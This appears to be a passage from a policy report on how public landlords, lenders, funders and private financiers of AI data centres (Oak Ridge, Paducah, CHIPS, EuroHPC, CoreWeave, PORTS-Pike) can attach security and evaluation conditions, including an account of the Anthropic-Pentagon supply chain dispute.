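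The request gave the department another way to impose conditions on the developer. A tenant needed written approval to sublet, which the department could withhold for any justifiable reason. If Hillside held the lease and wanted to sublet its server halls to Quill, the department could refuse until Quill accepted a security audit. But if Hillside ran the servers and sold Quill computing time, Quill would be a customer rather than a subtenant, and the sale would not need the department's approval. To control both cases, a drafter should require approval for large capacity contracts as well as subleases.

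Security counted for little in choosing the winner. The most important factors were the bidder's finances and what the government would receive in return for the land. The project plan was among the least important factors, and the security plan was one of its 17 parts. Bidders therefore had more reason to offer higher rent than better security.

These terms have not governed any project either. A department spokesman said in August 2026 that it had received proposals but was turning them down for now, Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The only reason the department gave was that it had decided to concentrate on completing leases at Portsmouth, Ohio, and Paducah, Kentucky.

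### The leases under negotiation

The Paducah project is far larger than anything Oak Ridge could have held. In July 2026, the Energy Department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus on the site of another former uranium plant. NextEra Energy, a power company, would build two gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage for the campus. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) emphasises that the project would generate more power than it needs and send the surplus to the regional grid. The department links this to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a White House initiative meant to keep data centres from raising other customers' bills. The department announced no conditions on model security or evaluation, although the lease could contain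 some.

A public landlord can have the advantage of setting conditions earlier than a bank, as Paducah shows. Larch reached Hillside only after Quill had signed its lease, but at Paducah the government chose the developer first. Brookfield was still talking to possible users of the $100 billion campus in July, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). If the department puts a flow-down clause in the ground lease before Brookfield signs its tenants, every tenant will know about the duty before agreeing a price.

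The Department of Energy's solicitation for its Paducah site required applicants to build, operate and eventually dismantle their projects at their own expense, according to POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*. The department's authority to lease the land comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and a 1993 law that lets it lease out property it does not need. How far such authority allows an agency to regulate a tenant's AI models is a separate legal question.

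The government has a similar opportunity at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where in July 2026 it chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports that this was not a final award and that any agreement still depended on permits and on safety and security reviews. Officials can require acceptable results in those reviews before the lease takes effect.

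### How an Energy Department loan works

The government can also attach conditions to loans. The Energy Department's main lending power comes from Title 17 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Typically, the Federal Financing Bank, a government lender, provides the money and the department guarantees the whole debt. A loan can cover up to 80 percent of a project's eligible costs and run for up to 30 years. The Oak Ridge request explains the programme to bidders because some might have wanted a loan for the power plants on their sites.

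A project must fit one of the programme's legal categories. Under Section 1703, it must use innovative technology or have investment from a state energy-financing institution. Section 1706, which Congress expanded in 2025, covers projects that replace or restart idle energy infrastructure, increase the output of working infrastructure, or supply electricity needed to keep the grid reliable. The department's examples of eligible projects include nuclear reactors, grid improvements and energy infrastructure for data centres, but not data-centre servers.

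An applicant first meets officials to discuss whether the project is eligible. The department then reviews the application in two stages, first checking the legal requirements and then the project's finances and readiness. If the project passes, outside advisers examine it in detail at the applicant's expense while the two sides negotiate a term sheet, a summary of the loan's main terms.

The department then offers a conditional commitment, which includes the agreed term sheet but releases no money. The borrower must meet the listed conditions before financial close, when both sides sign the full loan documents. It must meet further conditions before drawing the money, and the department monitors the project until the borrower repays the loan. For Section 1706 loans, the department must make the conditional commitment by 30 September 2028.

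Anyone who wants a security or reporting duty in such a loan should raise it before the parties settle the term sheet. After the conditional commitment, a borrower may resist a new duty because it has arranged its other financing around the agreed terms. After financial close, the department would generally need the borrower's consent to add one.

Title 17 also has a rule against "double benefit", which generally prevents the department from guaranteeing a loan if it expects the project to rely on other federal property, grants or purchases. The rule has an exception for projects on federal land, but only if the tenant pays the full market rent entirely in cash and the money goes to the Treasury.

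Suppose Hillside leases federal land for $10 million a year and wants a Title 17 loan for a power plant on it. If Hillside pays the full rent in cash, it can use the exception. If it pays $7 million in cash and provides $3 million of computing time to government scientists, it does not meet the exception's terms and could lose the loan. Under the Oak Ridge request, bidders could offer computing in return for the land, but those seeking a loan had to explain how they would comply with this rule. A drafter who wants both public computing and a public loan should get the department's view before counting computing as rent.

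### What the loans pay for

The department's recent loans have mostly gone to electricity projects. In October 2025 it guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan to a subsidiary of the utility American Electric Power to upgrade about 5,000 miles of transmission lines. A month later it announced a $1 billion loan to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In February 2026 it announced $26.5 billion in loans to two subsidiaries of the utility Southern Company to build and improve power plants and transmission lines.

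By law, a utility that borrows under Section 1706 must assure the department that it will pass the financial benefit on to its customers or the communities it serves. This is the programme's main public-benefit condition, and it means that cheaper borrowing should lower electricity bills. The department can compare the loan's interest with what the utility would have paid a private lender, so the condition is much easier to check than a promise about AI models.

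The Three Mile Island loan shows how indirectly a public lender is connected to AI models. The government has a contract with Constellation, which has agreed to sell the reactor's output to Microsoft for 20 years. Microsoft is buying it to match electricity that its data centres use, and has separate contracts with its computing customers. The electricity flows into a shared grid, so nobody can trace it to a particular training run.

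This distance can weaken the government's leverage. Suppose the department lends $800 million to Alder, a power company, to build a gas plant for Hillside's data centre, and asks for the same annual security audit that Larch wanted. Alder controls only the plant, so it would have to require the audit in its power contract with Hillside, and Hillside would have to require it in Quill's lease. If Quill then turned the auditor away, the department could act only against Alder. Alder's strongest remedy would be to stop selling electricity to Hillside, but it needs the income from those sales to repay the department.

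A loan for a shared grid gives even less leverage. A transmission line may serve hospitals and homes as well as data centres, so cutting it off to punish one developer would be unacceptable. Utilities must also usually serve every customer in their area on terms approved by a state regulator, so a utility probably could not refuse to supply a data centre because a tenant had skipped a model evaluation.

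Distance matters much less when the condition is about electricity. Alder can read Hillside's meter, charge it for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less, and require it to cut its use during a shortage. The department could make a contract with Hillside on those terms a condition precedent to Alder's loan.

To make its conditions cover the servers, the department would do better to sign a separate agreement with Hillside and Quill, as Larch could with Quill, before it pays Alder anything. Both companies need the plant, so they have a reason to sign. This approach works best when a power plant has one main customer, as at Paducah. It would not work for a transmission upgrade that serves a million households, because no single customer's signature would justify delaying the upgrade.

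### A possible Pentagon loan to Fluidstack

A loan to a compute provider would avoid most of these links. The most likely federal source of such a loan is the Office of Strategic Capital, a Pentagon office that finances companies important to national security. The Korean news agency Newspim (오) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of 11 September 2026 that the office was discussing a loan of about $5 billion to Fluidstack, the GPU cloud whose lease obligations Google backed in the TeraWulf deal.

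Fluidstack would use the money to strengthen American manufacturing and supply of certain data-centre components, not to build new AI sites. The previous month, President Trump had declared a national emergency over the country's dependence on imported electrical equipment for data centres. The office has also agreed to finance rare-earth companies such as Vulcan Elements and drone makers such as Neros, so a loan to secure a supply chain would fit its usual purpose.

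The parties had not reached a final agreement at the time of that report, so the interest rate and other terms could still change. A Pentagon spokesman declined to comment on deals under negotiation. None of the reported terms covered how Fluidstack secures its servers or what its customers run on them.

The loan would still give the government a direct contract with a company that operates AI machines. A covenant can apply to the whole borrower even if the loan pays for only one part of its business. For example, the Pentagon could lend for transformers and require Fluidstack to report break-ins at all its data centres. If Fluidstack objected that break-ins have nothing to do with transformers, the Pentagon could reply that a serious theft would drive away customers and make Fluidstack less likely to repay.

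Fluidstack also has other sources of money, which weakens the government's bargaining position. According to 오, it had recently raised a further $1.5 billion from investors at a valuation of $18 billion, and it already has Google's guarantees. It could decline strict terms if the Pentagon's interest rate were only slightly better than other lenders'. For a duty that affects customers, the Pentagon would also need Google and Anthropic to agree to it or at least tolerate it, because much of Fluidstack's business depends on its partnerships with them.

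### Japan's money and American choices

Foreign governments can supply money while leaving the choice of projects to the US government. Japan committed to invest $550 billion in the United States as part of a 2025 trade agreement. A memorandum the two countries signed in September of that year lists energy and AI among the fields for investment. Japan's state-backed lender and export insurer provide much of the support through investments, loans and guarantees.

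The American president makes the final choice of projects. An investment committee under the US Commerce Secretary recommends them after consulting a second committee of American and Japanese members. Japan can decline to fund a project, but the United States may then raise tariffs on Japanese goods. The first projects, announced in February 2026, included a very large gas power station in Ohio, so this money also went first to electricity supply.

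This arrangement gives American officials the power to set conditions but leaves Japanese lenders with the risk of losing money. The officials could, for example, recommend only data centres that accept a security audit, and the lenders would bear any losses if the audit delayed construction or a breach led to default. The lenders can negotiate ordinary protections for their loans, but they would take a diplomatic risk by holding up a project the president had chosen. An American drafter who wants a safety condition should therefore settle it with the Commerce Department before the president chooses a project.

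### Should public support carry these conditions?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, favours a deal in which federal agencies help AI companies build data centres quickly by opening public land, speeding up permits and supporting new power supplies, and the companies commit to stronger security in return. It argues that the country needs the data centres on its own soil, but that building them achieves little if a rival government can steal the models inside. Companies may underinvest in security on their own because they bear the whole cost while the country shares the benefit.

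Executive Order 14141 attempted a similar exchange but required much more than security. A company willing to guard its weights might have refused the rules on hourly clean power or American chips. A narrower offer would probably attract more companies, but it would still miss those that can get power and permits elsewhere, which may include the richest developers with the most valuable models.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wants public support to carry binding public-benefit conditions, with a clawback that takes effect automatically if a company breaks them. Companies often promise jobs or local benefits while they are seeking support, then ask for easier terms once the building is up. With an automatic clawback, enforcement does not depend on the officials who approved the project, who may not want to admit that it has failed.

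Clawbacks suit grants and tax relief better than leases, because a tenant that pays market rent and all its own costs has received no government money to recover. A public landlord could instead ask for a deposit that the tenant forfeits if it skips a security audit, much as the Oak Ridge request required tenants to provide a bond to pay for clearing the site. Banks may object to automatic penalties, because a large one could leave a struggling borrower unable to repay its loans.

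The Trump White House regards many conditions as burdens on building. In Executive Order 14318 and the AI Action Plan, published the same day, it argued that permits and regulation were slowing construction the country needs to stay ahead in AI. Each added condition can require another plan and another official to review it, and can create another ground for a lawsuit. The delay could be costly, because the company pays interest on billions of dollars of debt while earning nothing from a building it cannot yet use.

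But the administration does accept some conditions. Its Oak Ridge terms let officials remove a project partner or end a lease over foreign influence, with no right of appeal, and companies still submitted proposals. At Paducah, it has emphasised protecting other electricity customers. The disagreement is about which risks justify a condition, and the current terms address foreign ownership far more than dangerous models. Nobody has tested whether a duty to have models evaluated would drive bidders away, because the only federal lease terms that included one no longer applied when the Energy Department invited its first applications.

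## Using grants, subsidised computing time and government purchasing

A federal landlord or lender keeps a claim on its tenant or borrower for decades, but a company that spends a grant as agreed owes nothing back. The funder's leverage therefore depends heavily on when it pays out the money.

If the agency pays the invented $40 million grant towards Hillside's substation in four equal instalments, and Hillside stops its security audits after the third, the agency can withhold the last $10 million. To recover the other $30 million, it has to pursue a company that has already spent the money and pledged its building to Larch Bank, which would be repaid first from any sale. The agency would have been safer with a larger final instalment, or with a promise from Hillside's parent company to pay any clawback.

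Governments can also subsidise computing time by the hour, exempt equipment from tax each time a company buys it, or pay for AI services as they use them. They can then still withhold subsidies, exemptions or payments years after signing.

### What the CHIPS Act awards required

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the US Commerce Department $39 billion to subsidise chip factories. These awards are the most extensive American precedent for attaching conditions to grants in the AI supply chain.

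The department paid each award in instalments as the company reached the construction and production milestones listed in its agreement. A company that postponed a factory therefore received its money later, and the department did not have to prove a breach to delay payment.

Recipients also agreed not to expand chip production significantly in "countries of concern", including China, for ten years. Under the department's rules, a company could not add space or production lines that raised an existing advanced plant's capacity by more than 5 percent, so a plant making 20,000 wafers a month could add no more than 1,000. The limit for plants using older technology was 10 percent. A data-centre grant could set a similar measurable limit, such as a cap on the AI chips a recipient installs in those countries.

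Another term restricted joint research and technology licensing with "foreign entities of concern". AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* cites this term as a strong example because the department's rule allows it to recover up to the full award after a breach. The institute argues that many other CHIPS conditions were not legally binding and that officials weakened them in practice.

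Companies that received more than $150 million also had to share profits that far exceeded their own forecasts, with the amount shared capped at 75 percent of the award. The requirement discouraged applicants from forecasting low profits to win a larger grant.

The terms on share buybacks were weaker. Companies could not spend the grants on buying back their own shares, and the department favoured applicants that promised to limit all buybacks. But a company can spend a grant on its factory and use the cash this saves to buy shares. The AI Now Institute points to the defence company BAE Systems, which won one of the first awards, worth $35 million, during a multibillion-dollar buyback programme. A grant for data-centre security has the same weakness if the recipient would have bought the equipment anyway. The agency should first ask for the recipient's existing security budget and pay only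 for additions to it.

### How Intel's grant became government shares

By August 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion of its CHIPS grants and was still waiting for $5.7 billion. The Trump administration agreed to pay the rest in exchange for shares. According to Intel, the government's $8.9 billion investment combined the unpaid grants with $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. The government would receive 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake (Chowdhry, 2025, *Intel*).

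Intel and the government amended the grant agreement five days after signing the share agreement, according to a regulatory filing (Intel, 2025). Reuters reported that the amendment removed the project milestones but kept several other restrictions. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, describes the changes to the money Intel had already received and the government's rights as a shareholder.

| Term | Original grant | After August 2025 |
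|---|---|---|
| Payment | As Intel reached milestones | The remaining $5.7 billion paid early, for shares |
| Clawback and profit sharing | Applied to the grant | Removed from the $2.2 billion already paid |
| Expansion in countries of concern | Restricted for ten years | Restriction kept |
| Buybacks and dividends | Intel could not use the grant for them | Restriction kept |
| Control of Intel's factories | Limits on selling control | Limits kept, plus a government right to buy more shares |

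The Commerce Department had enforced the milestones by withholding money, but it gave up the clawback without ever using it against Intel. In return, the public will gain if Intel's share price rises, whereas the profit-sharing term would have paid out only if Intel greatly exceeded its forecasts. Intel, which badly needed cash, got it sooner.

The government also lost most of its influence over the construction schedule. Its shares do not replace that influence, because it has no board seat and has agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Owning shares may make it more reluctant to enforce the remaining terms, since a large penalty would reduce the value of its stake.

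The right to buy more shares works as a penalty. If Intel's ownership of its factory business falls below 51 percent, the government can buy up to another 5 percent of Intel's shares at $20 each. At a market price of $30, the government would gain $10 on each share at the other shareholders' expense, but at $15 the right would be worthless. The penalty is therefore weakest when Intel is in trouble, which is also when it is most likely to consider selling its factories. A fixed cash penalty would not shrink with the share price, although a struggling company might be unable to pay it.

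### Buying computing time in Europe

The European Union is using a purchase contract to help finance very large AI data centres, which it calls AI gigafactories. The buyer is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a public body through which the EU and national governments fund supercomputers. In July 2026 it opened a tender for four medium-sized sites and three large ones. At full size, each medium-sized site must have the computing power of at least 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and each large site at least 100,000.

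EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) puts the cost at €4 billion to €5 billion or more per site. The winning companies pay for construction and operation. They have up to 18 months after signing to install the first chips and pass a technical audit. The public buyers start paying for computing time only after that, in instalments over five years.

For the first phase of a medium-sized site, the EU offers €100 million, and national governments must at least match it. If they paid a combined €200 million in five equal yearly payments, €120 million would remain unpaid after two years. The unpaid money would give them more leverage late in the contract than a construction grant would. But companies must borrow more to build, and their banks must trust that the site will pass the audit. The EU's share cannot exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, so private customers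 and investors must support most of the project.

The operator must accept extensive European control. The site must be in an EU member state, and EU owners must control the company leading the project. Qualified staff working in the EU must run critical services, and operating data must stay in the EU. Bidders must also plan for a European software system within four years of the site's opening. A Public Governance Body must approve substantial changes to the site's ownership, finances or legal structure. Its members will represent the European Commission and the governments that contribute money, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of non-binding slides.

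The site's operator must screen its users, and agreements with non-European users that raise security or strategic concerns need the Public Governance Body's approval. A large cloud company can rent part of a site and resell it under its own data rules, but the screening still applies to its customers. The operator's contract with the cloud company would therefore need a flow-down clause that passes on the screening requirement, as would TeraWulf's contract with Fluidstack.

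These rules could also help keep dangerous users away from large amounts of computing, but their main purpose is European autonomy. The tender's minimum requirements cover sovereignty, power supply and computing capacity, but not testing frontier models before release. Developers using the site still have to comply with the EU's AI Act.

The terms do not yet bind any operator. EuroHPC set a deadline of 3 December 2026 for bids to build the large sites. In November it extended the deadline for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 because some governments needed more time to approve their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

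### India's subsidised GPU hours

India subsidises users' computing bills instead of buying a share of each site. Under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme approved in March 2024, cloud companies bid to supply GPUs at a fixed hourly price from data centres in India. Startups, researchers, students and public bodies apply for computing time through a government portal, and the government covers up to 40 percent of the cost. By the end of 2025, the scheme offered more than 38,000 GPUs at an average subsidised price of about 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar.

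If a startup ordered 10 million rupees of computing time over ten months, the government could contribute up to 400,000 rupees a month. It could require a security report before renewing the subsidy each month, and could stop paying without having to recover earlier payments. The startup would then have to pay the full price or find another funder. The cloud company would lose little if it could rent the same GPUs to someone else, so the threat of losing the subsidy influences users more than providers.

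Most recipients are also far from the frontier. One of the largest allocations went to the Indian developer Sarvam AI, which received 4,096 H100 chips for six months in 2025. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40 percent utilisation, those chips would take about 706 days to reach the 10²⁶ operations that the United States once used as its reporting threshold. Conditions on subsidised hours can help smaller developers build good security habits, but they are unlikely to affect a company that rents 100,000 chips at full price.

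### State tax exemptions

Tax relief reaches the largest campuses. More than 30 American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. The 200-megawatt campus that Van Nieuwerburgh priced needs $5.6 billion of computing equipment, so an exemption from a 6 percent tax would save its owner $336 million. The owner has to replace its chips every few years and will want the exemption each time. A state can therefore enforce its conditions by refusing relief on the next purchase, which is easier than recovering tax it has already waived.

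The existing conditions mostly concern investment, jobs and wages, and states check them on different schedules. Under the rules in force in 2025, Virginia generally required $150 million of investment and 50 well-paid jobs, and companies had to report to the state's economic development agency every year. Texas gave companies five years to invest $200 million and required 20 jobs. Washington State gave them six years to meet its hiring target. Texas and Washington could demand the unpaid tax from a company that did not meet the conditions.

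A deadline several years away suits a construction target but works poorly for a security duty, because an intruder could steal model weights in the second year. Annual reporting is better, but a company's report on itself is weak evidence. The AI Now Institute recommends independent records, such as the wage data that employers file for unemployment insurance. For security, a state could require a certificate from an outside auditor before renewing the exemption each year.

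The certificate would need to cover whoever buys the servers. If Quill owns the servers in Hillside's building, it receives most of the tax benefit, so the state can require the audit from Quill directly. This avoids the problem Larch had with a loan agreement that Quill never signed.

### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

A government can also use its purchasing power to remove restrictions on AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

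The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. In autumn 2025 the department, now also called the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in all the department's contracts for AI services. The following month he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He warned that if it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use emergency production powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

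Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. The department also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

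Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and that lawmakers did not anticipate what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. It had offered to help the department move to another supplier. In court, it argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety.

The department held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. In court, the government argued that it could not trust Anthropic to keep its models dependable for military work.

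The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In August 2026, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had no authority to bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The court accepted that the department could choose another supplier. It also found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy through the technology or see directly how the department used Claude.

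In September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the opposite way on the other law, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority noted that Anthropic builds some restrictions into Claude, and found it reasonable to fear that the company might design the model to refuse authorised military tasks. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, who wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

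The courts' technical findings are less contradictory than they appear. Anthropic may be unable to interfere with a model the department already runs, but it could still train the next version to refuse certain work. A contract could address the concern about new versions by requiring the supplier to disclose changes in what a model refuses and letting the buyer test each version before switching to it. That would not resolve the disagreement over which uses to allow.

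For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The appeals court's ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling extends a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

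The dispute also matters to lenders. Amazon and Google both supply computing to Anthropic and work for the Defense Department. If the ban on unrelated business had remained in force, they might have had to give up one of those customers, along with income that supports their investments in data centres.

A lender can also create this kind of conflict. Suppose Larch requires Quill to prohibit fully autonomous weapons in every customer contract, and the Defense Department then insists on a contract that permits all lawful uses. Quill would have to break its promise to Larch or lose the sale. The loan agreement should list the restrictions Quill must keep even if it loses government business, and require Quill to tell Larch before agreeing to change any others.

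### Choosing an instrument

A public funder can choose between these instruments in five steps:

1. Name the behaviour and the company that controls it. If that company will not sign the agreement, add a flow-down clause or choose an instrument it will sign.
2. For something the company does once, such as building a secure server hall, use a grant. Pay most of it after an inspector has approved the work.
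3. For a duty that continues for years at a large site, consider tax relief. Require an outside audit before each renewal, and give the relief to whoever buys the servers.
4. To influence startups and researchers, offer computing credits in small amounts and make each new amount depend on compliance. Use a purchase contract for a large developer or provider that wants government business, and pay as it delivers the service. Put the condition in the tender, and check that other agencies do not demand the opposite.
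5. Imagine a breach in the last year of the agreement and count the money the funder could still withhold. If it is too little to matter, move some payments later or require a guarantee before signing.

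## What private lenders, guarantors and chip suppliers require

Private lenders expect to be repaid with interest and usually have no public goal. When they finance AI computing, they have three main worries. The chips may lose value faster than the borrower repays the loan. The data centre may open late, leaving the borrower to pay interest on machines that are not yet earning revenue. The customer whose payments were meant to cover the loan may stop paying.

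Most of these loans are confidential, but CoreWeave, a listed GPU cloud company, has filed one of its agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The *Credit Agreement* (2026) lets a special-purpose vehicle borrow up to $3.1 billion to buy servers. The vehicle repays the loan with revenue from customer contracts.

### The covenants in a CoreWeave loan

| What the lenders fear | Terms that answer it |
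|---|---|
| The chips lose value | A cap on each instalment, based on the chips it pays for, and a schedule for repaying the principal |
| Construction runs late | A monthly construction report, and in some cases the customer's written acceptance of the machines before the lenders pay |
| A customer stops paying | A minimum ratio of income to debt payments, a cash reserve and limits on changing the main contracts |
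| The lenders cannot reach the chips | Serial numbers for the server racks, and access agreements with the data-centre owners |

The repayment schedule matters because chips lose value quickly. Suppose a provider borrows $70 million to buy $100 million of chips, which lose $25 million of value each year. If it repays the loan in four equal yearly instalments, after two years it owes $35 million and the chips are worth $50 million. If it repays nothing until the fourth year, after two years it still owes $70 million, and the lender could no longer recover the full debt by selling the chips.

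To guard against a failing customer, the lenders require the borrower's income to be at least 1.35 times its debt payments, tested monthly over the previous three months. A borrower that owes $100 million over three months therefore needs about $135 million. If it expects $150 million, including $20 million a month from one customer, losing one month of that customer's payments would reduce the ratio to 1.30, below the minimum. CoreWeave can repair a breach by putting more money into the borrower within a set period.

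The agreement also covers conduct that has little to do with chips. The borrower must maintain and enforce policies to prevent corruption, money laundering and sanctions violations. If it fails to, the lenders can treat the failure as an event of default immediately, without the 30 days the borrower gets to fix many other breaches. The borrower must also comply with data-protection laws, but it has 30 days to fix a breach, and the covenant excuses lapses that would not seriously harm the business. The lenders are stricter about sanctions than about data, perhaps because banks can face penalties if their money reaches a sanctioned company.

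Two ordinary covenants come close to a security duty. The first lets the lenders' agent send people to "visually inspect" the borrower's property, and the borrower pays for one visit a year. An inspector could count the servers and look at the locks, but would have no right under the clause to test passwords or read access logs. The second requires the borrower to report any fire, theft or other loss to the project that exceeds $80 million. Copying a customer's model weights would leave every server in place, so the borrower might not have to report such a theft unless it threatened the borrower's own finances.

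### When a loan discourages suspension

A compute provider can cut off a customer whose model has become dangerous, but doing so could lead to default on a loan like CoreWeave's. The borrower needs its lenders' consent to suspend a main customer contract if the suspension would probably cause serious financial harm. A suspension of a customer contract for any reason also becomes an event of default unless the borrower replaces the contract with a comparable one within 90 days. The clause does not mention resuming service as a remedy.

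Stopping one of the customer's programs for a day would probably not count as suspending the contract, but closing the whole account might. A provider that had promised a public funder to suspend any developer without a valid evaluation certificate could then break its promise to the bank by suspending one.

The loan agreement can prevent this conflict by making an exception for suspensions that follow a listed event, such as a missing certificate or a regulator's order. It should also say that restoring service within the 90 days cures the default. The lenders would still want their interest during a suspension, so they might agree more readily if the provider could pay it from the cash reserve and refill the reserve later.

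### Who holds what at PORTS-Pike

Loans like CoreWeave's depend on customers who can be trusted to pay for years. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so its chip supplier, Nvidia, has guaranteed part of the money for its largest planned campus. In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, would build, own and operate the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. The campus is planned to have 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, not counting power for cooling. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts and has an option to support the other 3.75.

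| Part of the campus | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Land | Part private, part leased from the US Department of Energy |
| Gas plant | The US government, with Japanese finance, by one account |
| Buildings | SB Energy |
| Chips | Nvidia supplies them and OpenAI operates them |

Published accounts of the gas plant differ. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* reports that the plant is 9.2 gigawatts, that the US government owns it, and that Japan is financing it under its trade deal. SiliconANGLE describes a $33 billion power plant that SB Energy and OpenAI plan to build. Anyone drafting a condition about electricity would need to establish who owns the plant before deciding who should sign.

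SB Energy will also need to borrow for the campus. According to a report carried by Euronext, the debt would probably include project loans and might include public bonds. Those lenders would need a flow-down clause in OpenAI's lease to extend a security audit to the machines.

SB Energy may also be reluctant to enforce such a clause, because its tenant, OpenAI, is one of its investors. OpenAI also holds warrants in SB Energy, which it received for becoming the main tenant at another campus in Texas. W.Media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* values the warrants at $5.5 billion at the end of June 2026. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) reports that SB Energy has warned investors that its board may face conflicts of interest when enforcing its rights against a related tenant. A lender would therefore be safer if it had a direct agreement with OpenAI.

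### What happens if OpenAI stops paying

Nvidia's guarantee is capped at $105 billion across nine buildings. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia had earlier considered guaranteeing about $250 billion. The final version is mainly a residual value guarantee, like Meta's at Hyperion, and OpenAI remains responsible for the rent. Nvidia states in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that its support also covers defined portions of the lease and power payments.

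A missed rent payment would not send SB Energy straight to Nvidia for the main sum. The published accounts describe roughly this order:

1. SB Energy sends a default notice to the tenant, an OpenAI affiliate, with a copy to Nvidia. The tenant has a set time to pay.
2. Nvidia then has its own period in which it may pay the rent and keep the lease alive. It has no obligation to do so.
3. If the default continues and qualifies under the guarantee, Nvidia checks the claim and can choose a remedy.
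4. Unless Nvidia takes over the lease or postpones the process, SB Energy looks for a new tenant at the same price. If it cannot find one, it tries to sell the building.
5. Nvidia pays the remaining shortfall, up to the cap.
6. Nvidia can then claim that money back from OpenAI, which has promised to reimburse it.

In the third step, Nvidia can choose from five remedies, according to The Next Web: take over the lease, require SB Energy to find a new tenant, start a sale, let the lease end, or postpone the decision for up to a year while covering the project's costs. Taking over the lease would give Nvidia server halls designed for its own chips, which it could offer to another AI company.

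Avcioglu (2026) explains in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* that Nvidia calculates the shortfall by comparing a guaranteed minimum value with what SB Energy recovers from reletting or selling a building. If a building with a $12 billion minimum sold for $9 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion.

OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia is worth most if OpenAI still has money. The promise gives a solvent OpenAI a good reason not to abandon a building merely because it has found a cheaper one. If a disaster bankrupted OpenAI, Nvidia would be one creditor among many and might recover very little.

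### When the guarantee begins and ends

The guarantee does not cover a failed construction project. Nvidia (2026) said in its report for the quarter to July that each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for that building begins, provided SB Energy has met the conditions for the building to be ready for service. Nvidia repeated this on 17 November 2026. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) quotes the company as expecting the first guarantee to start in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins at the end of January 2028. Nvidia's exposure will rise as each building opens and then fall as OpenAI pays its rent.

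Nvidia said in November that it had not yet paid anything under its guarantees, which have a combined maximum of $118 billion. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said its support for GPU clouds applies only if partners can build and deliver the capacity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*.

SB Energy therefore has a strong incentive to finish each building. A drafter could use that incentive by making a satisfactory security audit a condition for a building to be ready for service. Without the audit there would be no guarantee, so the banks would press SB Energy to complete it. The audit could cover locks, access controls and the network equipment that SB Energy installs. OpenAI's servers would need a separate audit after they arrived.

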